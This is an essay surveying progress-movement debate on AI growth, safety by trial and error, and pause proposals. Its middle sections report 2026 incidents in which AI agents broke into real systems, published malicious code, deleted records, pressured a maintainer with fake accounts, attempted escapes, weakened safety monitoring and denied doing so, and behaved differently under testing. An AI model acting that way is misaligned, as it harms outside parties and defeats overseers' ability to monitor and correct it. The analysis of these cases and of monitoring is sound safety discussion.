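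These numbers show that explosive growth hasn't begun, though few people were claiming it had. They can't be used to distinguish Cowen's half a percentage point from no effect, since growth in output per hour often varies by more than that from year to year. They are also little evidence of what would happen if AI could do most jobs, because it can't yet.

In research, AI has done much more. Carollo and colleagues cite its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and its use in speeding up AI research. This is good evidence for Besiroglu's premise that AI can replace researchers at some tasks. But Clancy, too, would expect the fastest progress in mathematics, because it requires no laboratories, patients or building permits.

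Cowen said in the Sana interview that he expected AI to solve many of the great open problems in mathematics, but asked, "what do you do with that?" He thinks living standards will rise only when people turn the results into products, which takes experiments, regulators' approval and public trust. Faster drug trials or cheaper construction would therefore be stronger evidence of a coming boom than another mathematical proof.

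### How far the sceptics have moved

Progress writers who expected slow change have revised their opinion of AI much more than their growth forecasts. At the movement's 2024 conference, Cowen told podcast host Dwarkesh Patel why he thought AI would not cause explosive growth. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen 2026), a July talk at Google DeepMind, he was "completely willing to accept" very powerful AI and predicted that people would have to rebuild every human institution. He still thought this would take much longer than a year or two. America took forty years to make full use of electricity, and he expects AI to be quicker. He told Sana that he would raise his forecast immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI, but he considers this highly unlikely.

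Jones is more open to the possibility of fast growth. The Chinese translation of his journal article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), describes growth above 5% as possible if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, though over decades. It also discloses that he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic from 30 June 2026. The company first approached him when the article was already in proof.

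Besiroglu has also kept his growth forecast. In 2025, Patel introduced him and his Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil as people who thought transformative AI was at least twenty years away but were convinced that explosive growth would follow.

Clancy remains a sceptic. His *Asterisk* essay "Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?" (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The typical superforecaster began at 5% and the typical AI expert at 25%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters were at 2.5% and the experts were still at 25%. In a later study, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each learning the other side's case, and they didn't converge either. Clancy concludes that the arguments on both sides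 are weak, and that people rely on beliefs they formed long before they thought about AI.

Most people still don't expect a sudden change. Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that, in a survey that spring, about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public alike expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much as it did in 2026.

Some of the people who disagree have made a bet, described in Moll's *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on whether American GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and two others staked $60,000 that it will. Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it won't, so the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven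 Growth* (2026), the post announcing the bet on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, sided with Moll.

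## Can AI be made safe by trial and error?

If Cowen is right that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, people will have time to find its faults and fix them. Most progress advocates expect companies to make AI safe by releasing systems, finding out what goes wrong, and repairing it, roughly as happened with fire protection and aviation. For years, people argued about whether this could work for AI by comparing it with older technologies. Then, in the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies and a British government institute disclosed dozens of cases in which AI agents had misbehaved, including some in which agents broke into real organisations' computer systems.

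### What learning from failure requires

Trial and error works only if somebody notices the failure and society survives it. Engineers also have to understand what caused it, or they may repair the wrong thing. And they have to finish before a more capable system arrives, because that system could do much more damage with the same fault:

time to notice + time to understand + time to repair < time until the next, more capable system

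Aircraft makers usually meet all these conditions. A crash is obvious, it kills hundreds of people at worst, and investigators can study the wreckage. The next airliner model is also years away, whereas the next AI system may be only months away.

### The incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic described three break-ins by Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other companies to search their records too. In September it reported a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

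All four happened during hacking exercises that an outside company had built. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen computer systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records. An unreleased research model got into one outside system, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into others.

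The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* says it had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters. In a technical paper quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, AISI reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs of two exercises. In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, harmed nobody. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

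In September, OpenAI began publishing reports on its agents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest batch involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In June, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal.

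### How long the failures went unnoticed

AISI was the quickest. Its security team spotted unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began.

Anthropic found its first three incidents only by reviewing about 141,000 test records. That search missed the Opus 4.6 break-in of January, which staff came across in August while assembling records for METR. If attack abilities double every five months, as IFP estimates, the newest systems were by then about 2.6 times as capable as those of January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

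OpenAI labelled two of the incidents it disclosed in October "critical", but it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach until September. In another case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

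Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of the filters meant to stop people using Claude for chemical or biological weapons.

So people could find these failures, but often only by looking for them. Most of the failures also left accurate records. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, which made them easier to reconstruct than a failure an AI system tried to hide.

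### Why the damage was small

Nobody is known to have died or been seriously injured in these incidents. The Python repository removed the malicious package in less than an hour. On this evidence, society can easily survive the failures of present systems.

It is less clear that good safeguards were responsible for the outcome. Anthropic's research model stopped attacking when it recognised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so the company thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time.

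In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of misalignment in its models causing a catastrophe was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

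The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The company has since given METR more access. In September it agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to records and staff.

If METR is right that the damage in 2026 was small because the models were limited, it will not necessarily stay small as they improve. One limit that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its own argument is that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

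### Did anyone understand the failures?

In July, Anthropic thought the break-ins were close to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. Anthropic also sent Congress a letter that blamed the configuration mistake rather than misaligned goals, but later walked it back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through a critic's list of complaints that includes this letter.

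By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models explained away evidence that would have required them to stop, and that they were reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

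In October AISI published its own study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the attack. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, so correcting the internet settings would not remove the fault.

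Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it found a likely contributor. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up on impossible tasks, and another version without them. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. The company now calls removing those exercises a mistake.

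A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and gave it a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Trial and error needs results like this, which link a fault to something engineers can change. The experiment also shows that Anthropic had a partial remedy and dropped it because staff preferred the other product. Employers in Crawford's history of factory safety made similar choices until accidents became expensive.

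### Did repairs arrive in time?

All three organisations changed their practices. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI had rewritten its testing rules and that open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber tests. OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes made over a month, including monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic also set requirements for outside companies that run its models without the usual safeguards, and removed or repaired many of the training tasks that had rewarded bad behaviour.

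The new monitors reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried them on the old records. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

Repairing the models themselves is harder. Anthropic built simulations resembling the incidents and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In separate tasks, it counted attempts to get out of the test environment.

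| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts have clearly become rarer, but harmful actions have not. On that measure, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading much into small differences, because its simulation tempts the models to misbehave. The newer models took harmful actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was fake.

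Some of the improvement came before the diagnosis. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reason in a less biased way than Mythos 5, although Anthropic was not tracking this fault closely when it trained them. Anthropic attributes the improvement to other changes in training. This is good news about the models, but a company that improves something without measuring it could also make it worse without knowing.

Both companies also slowed some of their work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some development of its Astra model on 7 August, after tests showed large advances in programming and hacking. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development further while it overhauled its research and training systems. By December Astra was among the strongest models available to the public.

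The time until the next system may be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI accelerates that research, safety teams will have to work faster too, probably with AI's help.

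### Two readings of the same year

An optimist can say that trial and error worked. The failures came while the models were too weak to do great harm. Nearly all of Anthropic's and AISI's evidence came from tests with the usual safeguards turned off, so ordinary users are less likely to encounter this behaviour. The companies published embarrassing details, some within weeks, and other laboratories learned from them. American factory owners took decades to respond to much clearer warnings. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and thinks current training methods can probably fix these particular faults.

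A pessimist can answer that the warnings had come earlier. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in documents accompanying previous models, yet its tests before release did not reveal how bad they were in Mythos 5. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong, and its later one is incomplete. Failures also continued after the summer's repairs. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

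The optimist seems right about the harm so far and about the companies' willingness to learn. But the pessimist has the better argument about timing, because developers released new models before anyone fully understood what had gone wrong with the old ones.

### What progress writers concluded

IFP drew the most practical conclusions. In its August report, it uses the break-ins to support its proposals on incident reporting and on ways to verify a slowdown. In the weekly roundup *AI #181*, Mowshowitz lists "good marginal suggestions" from an institute for "marginal low regret progress", apparently referring to these proposals.

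Mowshowitz, who shares the movement's enthusiasm for most other technology, is gloomier about making AI safe. He thinks Anthropic can probably fix its operations if AI safety mainly needs well-run companies that care about it, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the difficulties go well beyond that.

Cowen's August post on put options doesn't mention the break-ins, and neither do the titles of Crawford's newsletters that summer. But the Anthropic incidents fit the kind of industrial accident that Crawford had said in February people underrated, because the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they were given. The incidents can't show whether he was right to expect a different danger from later systems.

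Moody, writing for the technology site Techdirt, objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and obscures the real issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but the failures are no less serious, since an agent that deletes a company's records does the same harm whether or not it has intentions. He also reports that the incidents led worried researchers to call for a slowdown.

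### What would tell the readings apart

The easiest thing to watch is how long a failure goes undiscovered. Companies are learning if their own monitors catch new incidents within hours, but they are falling behind if outsiders keep finding them or old ones keep surfacing after several months.

A better test is whether the faults return in models that companies train after diagnosing the faults. This takes many runs, because when a test finds no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model that behaved perfectly in 150 runs might still fail 2% of the time. To show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 runs, a company would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

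Even that many tests would prove little if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to be safer or only to score well on safety benchmarks. Developers could check how reliable their tests are by using them to predict how often a model will misbehave in real use, and publishing the prediction before release. Accurate predictions for several models in a row would support the optimists, and repeated surprises the pessimists.

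The severity of incidents matters as well as their frequency. If each more capable generation of models causes fewer and smaller incidents, developers are fixing problems fast enough. But a falling count could be misleading if the worst incidents do more damage.

The last thing to watch is how a company responds to a serious fault it cannot explain. Trial and error requires it to hold back its next model until it can explain the fault, even if a competitor is about to release its own.

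## Reactions to calls for a pause, from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and politicians have repeatedly asked AI companies to hold back more powerful models. Their proposals ranged from a six-month delay to a permanent ban. By the autumn of 2026, the head of Anthropic was also asking for slower development, though he still rejected a pause. Most of the progress advocates who responded to these appeals opposed them, but their objections applied much better to some proposals than to others.

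### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the first widely noticed call for a pause in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

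More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories who drew attention were mostly scientists and entrepreneurs, not writers on progress. But a missing signature is weak evidence of someone's views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, didn't sign because he thought the letter was far too mild.

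Cowen's essay urging Americans to go ahead with AI development appeared the week the letter became news. His argument about China applies to any pause the United States adopts alone. Thierer argued later that year that pauses were largely futile for the same reason.

Crawford's principles were more compatible with a pause, since he accepts some temporary bans on research. But the 2023 open letter's requirement that AI systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is close to the "proven safe" standard he rejects.

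Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked why the proposed pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. None of them had signed the March letter, but their positions were consistent because the new statement did not call for anyone to stop work.

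Marc Andreessen replied a week later in "Why AI Will Save the World". He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported for profit. In his view, the bootleggers were the heads of AI companies who wanted rules that kept out competitors. A profit motive is a good reason to read their proposals closely, but it doesn't explain why Bengio, who had no such company to protect, also signed.

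People who feared AI also disagreed about a pause. In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would help.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute issued another call on 22 October 2025, this time to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio signed again, and the other signatories included fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

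This proposal was narrower than the 2023 letter in one respect, because companies could keep improving their models up to some point. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would have to stop companies somewhere short of it. Dean Ball, the former Roots of Progress fellow, argued against the proposal in his debate with Max Tegmark, who defended it.

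The campaign also attracted people with little interest in the details of AI research. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which supports keeping humans in charge of AI, is endorsed by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the campaign group Pause AI. Crawford also wants humans to govern AI, so a progress advocate could share that aim and still oppose a ban.

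### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026 hundreds of economists, joined by computer scientists and some technology executives, signed a four-sentence letter organised by Stanford's digital economy lab. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. According to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they wanted leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing humans. The letter did not ask for a slowdown. The same month, a group of AI company employees went further and wrote about "pacing", and IFP responded to them with its 23 recommendations.

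In early September Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned. He believed that AI capable of recursive self-improvement (building better versions of itself) had a non-trivial chance of leading to human extinction. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, admits that he saw little significance in the news at first, since he had known for years that many people in the industry held such views. He came to think the resignation mattered because most people assume that anyone who really believed AI was so dangerous wouldn't build it, and Coxon's decision to quit fit that expectation.

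Yglesias wanted to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement" and proposed a sequence of steps for doing so. He asked sceptics to explain what was wrong with the argument for the risk, instead of pointing out that the first people to worry about it were eccentric. He noted that eccentrics also start most successful long-shot companies.

That same weekend, Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried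 that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

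*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Andreessen had raised a similar suspicion in 2023 and concluded that governments should leave AI alone, but Karpf thinks it shows why somebody other than Amodei should set the pace.

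In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

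He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In December, the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies were still training models, and Anthropic was continuing its smaller experiments. A six-week delay by a single company apparently gives the world almost no extra time, though it may make that company's model safer.

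### The fight over a ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further than Amodei does. It would "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI".

James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, was dismayed to find sympathy for a ban among people who want more housing, energy and growth. He was criticising his own side, since he greets his newsletter's readers as "pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers". In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed the calls for a permanent ban to people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic economy.

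Pethokoukis had been moving towards this all summer. In July he questioned the economics of a scenario called *AI 2040* and wondered, in *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), whether the scenario's weaknesses should make readers doubt the policies it supports. In August he complained in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (Pethokoukis, 2026) that an "AI safety establishment" was already printing "permission slips".

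Pethokoukis (2026) made his fullest argument in October, in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*. He compares supporters of a ban to the characters in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, whose ancestors destroyed all thinking machines and forbade anyone to build more. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which civilisation survives a series of crises because its guardians keep their nerve. American growth has been slow for two decades, and he thinks this has fed populism, since people in a stagnant economy tend to see anyone else's gain as their own loss. He fears what another decade or two of slow growth would do to politics.

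This is a serious reason to want AI, and it follows from the movement's older worry about stagnation, but it is a weaker reason to oppose this ban. The bill's stated target is superintelligence, and Pethokoukis himself thinks advanced AI can speed up the economy even if nobody builds anything beyond human intelligence. If Cowen's modest growth forecast is right, a ban would have little effect on growth for a long time, although it might delay some cures. The loss would be large if Besiroglu is right about explosive growth, or if lawmakers set the capability threshold so low that the ban covered useful systems too.

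The comparison with Asimov is also less reassuring than it looks. The guardians in *Foundation* can stay calm because a mathematician has already calculated that things will probably turn out well, but nobody has made such a calculation for AI.

Other people who like technology were at least as alarmed as Yglesias. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a post on the blog he shares with Cowen, Tabarrok (2026) quoted Aaronson, who had questioned the pause letter three years earlier. Aaronson now described his position as a long scream. He thought the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms everything, had begun but was "wildly unevenly distributed", and that nobody would ever again need him to prove a theorem. He asked people to set aside their ideological agendas long enough to admit this.

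Moran (2026), in *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism*, reported on 2 October that a group of technology leaders and economists had described a high-growth future with AI and stressed its benefits for the economy and education. The headline presents this as a rebuke to people who worry about AI, but the article's summary describes the group as advocating "cautious AI growth", a phrase Amodei could also use for his own position.

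### Enforcement and rivals

The various appeals ask for quite different things:

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
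| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate at which capabilities improve | No date; he hopes to gain a year or two |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Development and use of superintelligence | Never |

Many critics say that nobody could enforce a pause. They had a strong case in 2023, because outsiders had few ways to find out what a laboratory was training. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with companies that let them in, and there is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But evaluators can't find a training run in a country that keeps them out, and the tools for checking data centres remotely hardly exist yet.

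A speed limit also needs a way to measure speed. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models (the models before any further training) over time. But further training and better software for agents can make a system much more capable without changing its base model's perplexity, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity and still speed up.

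The objection that a pause helps rivals depends on how long it lasts:

lead after a slowdown = lead before − months given up + months by which the rival also slows

IFP put America's lead over China at about eight months. If American companies gave up twelve months of progress and China carried on as before, China would end up four months ahead. The United States would therefore lose its lead if it alone took Amodei's "extra year or two", which is why he also wants tight export controls and an agreement with China. An American slowdown would probably slow China too, because Chinese companies learn partly from the outputs of American models and would have weaker models to learn from. Nobody knows how large this effect would be.

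Both a six-month pause and Anthropic's six weeks would fit within that lead. This objection is strong against a long pause by one country but much weaker against a short one that all the leading American companies observe. Amodei welcomes the White House's recent steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline falls far short of an agreed limit on the pace of AI development.

Some people also fear that a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and cause a recession. Yglesias replies that they wrongly assume the rest of the economy would stay the same. If companies stopped building data centres, he argues, the workers, materials and money would eventually go to other uses. He is right about the long run, but builders who lose their jobs one month won't all find new ones the next, so a gradual slowdown would do less harm than a sudden halt.

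### How a pause would end, and what it would buy

Progress advocates who remember what happened to nuclear power expect any temporary restriction to become permanent. The Sanders–Casar bill is meant to be permanent, and that is what is wrong with it. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to repeal the law before anyone could use their discovery.

The 2025 statement would lift its ban only with scientific consensus and public support, which may be very hard to get. Scientists rarely reach consensus about a machine that doesn't exist, and in a *Politico* poll that Pethokoukis cites, 63% of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity. A pause with a fixed end is less likely to become permanent, because people who want to extend it have to win the argument again. The pause before Asilomar did end. Anthropic's training delay has a set date, but its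 pause on releases depends on its own judgement of its filters.

Amodei objected to the 2023 letter mainly because he thought nobody could have used a pause well. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, so he thinks a year or two of extra alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

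He seems right about the experiments, but safety also needs institutions, and people could have started building those in 2023 without powerful models. The letter had called for outside audits, better oversight of computing power and more public money for safety research. Three and a half years later, Amodei was proposing embedded evaluators, and hardly anyone was working on verification even then. Six months would not have been enough to build these institutions, and the companies might have spent the time preparing bigger training runs.

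Mowshowitz asks what people would do with a superintelligence that followed their wishes. He reports that many people agree humans shouldn't hand the future over to AI, but that every known alternative to doing so looks worse once such a system exists. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he writes. He thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence before somebody has a better plan.

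### Who has moved

The clearest change has been among people who build AI. Amodei went from thinking a slowdown made little sense to delaying his own company's training run. Altman, who did not sign the 2023 letter, welcomed the call for pacing, and OpenAI has since agreed to accept some form of embedded evaluators. Musk had signed the letter, so his support for pacing is less of a change.

Within the progress movement, IFP has changed its position the most. It has gone from speeding up defences to designing mechanisms for a slowdown, though it does not yet recommend one. Yglesias, who is friendly with the abundance movement, had taken the risk seriously since 2021 but had held back from writing about it constantly. Mowshowitz was already worried in 2023.

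Cowen has hardly moved on this question. In the summer of 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that "the logic of artificial intelligence" would do more than anything else to set the pace. He wrote this before Amodei's essay. Three company heads say they favour slowing down, which is some evidence against him, though they have slowed very little so far. Thierer opposes a ban on superintelligence for much the same reasons he gave against pauses in 2023. Crawford rejected licences in 2024, but that does not settle his view of a voluntary six-week delay, which his principles do not rule out.

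The incidents of 2026 changed Amodei's mind because they were evidence about how AI behaves. Cowen's and Thierer's main objections are about China and what governments do with power, so another break-in may not persuade them. An agreement with China that both sides could verify would be more relevant, as would a company that stopped, repaired a serious fault and restarted on the date it had promised.

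## How the movement's magazines, fellowships and grants treat AI

Cowen, Crawford and Pethokoukis have explained their views of AI at length, but many more people write for the movement's magazines, take part in its fellowships or depend on its donors. Magazines, fellowships and grants also cost money, so they are some evidence of what the movement's leaders think is worth supporting.

### Magazines

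In 2025, Works in Progress, which had earlier carried Aschenbrenner's essay on growth and existential risk, published Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Demand for human radiologists is at an all-time high, even though radiology looks like one of the easiest medical jobs to automate because the images are digital, the tasks repeat and the benchmarks are clear. The article begins with CheXNet, an AI model from 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. The podcast version sums up the argument as "replacing humans with AI is harder than it seems".

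This fits Clancy's view that many small bottlenecks will slow AI's effect on the economy. But CheXNet is a narrow tool, so its history is weak evidence about an AI that could also talk to patients and consult other doctors.

The Argument, a newer magazine that covers abundance, progress and growth, went online in August 2025. One of its investors is Open Philanthropy, a funder best known in this dispute for its concern about AI risk.

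### The Roots of Progress fellowship

Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute runs a free course for people who want to write about progress. Each fellow publishes four essays with help from professional editors. The first three cohorts had 74 fellows. By 2026 they had published more than 1,500 essays and had over 150,000 subscribers, according to *Announcing the 2026 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive*.

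In 2024 the Roots of Progress Institute made AI a special theme of its fellowship, with three to five places for writers on the subject. In its call for applicants, *The Roots of Progress Fellowship*, the institute asked for writing on AI risk that steers "between complacency and doomerism". Safety was one of six suggested topics, which also included AI tutors, copyright, jobs and lessons from earlier technologies. On safety, the institute said people had already written a lot about existential risk, and asked for concrete work on smaller dangers.

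The 2026 call had no AI track, but it gave more weight to the larger dangers. One of its two themes, "Security & Resilience", listed misalignment, surveillance and "epistemic breakdown" (people losing the ability to tell what is true) as risks of more powerful AI. The institute invited people with a background in AI safety to apply. It also wrote that "the question is not whether to pursue progress", so the theme suited applicants who wanted to build defences much better than those who wanted to stop AI.

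The fellows' own biographies give a rough measure of how much of this writing concerns AI. The table counts every biography on the Roots of Progress Institute's fellowship page that names AI for any reason, and then those that also mention risk, safety or catastrophe:

| Cohort | Biographies | Name AI | Also mention risk, safety or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
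| 2025 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2026 | 41 | 11 | 3 |

Over the four years, 22 of 115 biographies (about 19%) mention AI, and seven of those also mention danger. The count misses some people because the page shows only the first few lines of most biographies from before 2026. For example, Dean Ball became the best-known AI writer of the four cohorts, but the lines shown for him don't mention AI.

The 2026 biographies are longer, which exaggerates the recent increase in mentions of AI. The Roots of Progress Institute also published short introductions to the fellows in each cohort, which are easier to compare. Five of the 31 introductions from 2025 mention AI (16%), as do eight of the 41 in *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (20%). On this measure, interest in AI has risen only slightly, and most fellows still write about subjects such as housing, energy, farming, medicine and immigration.

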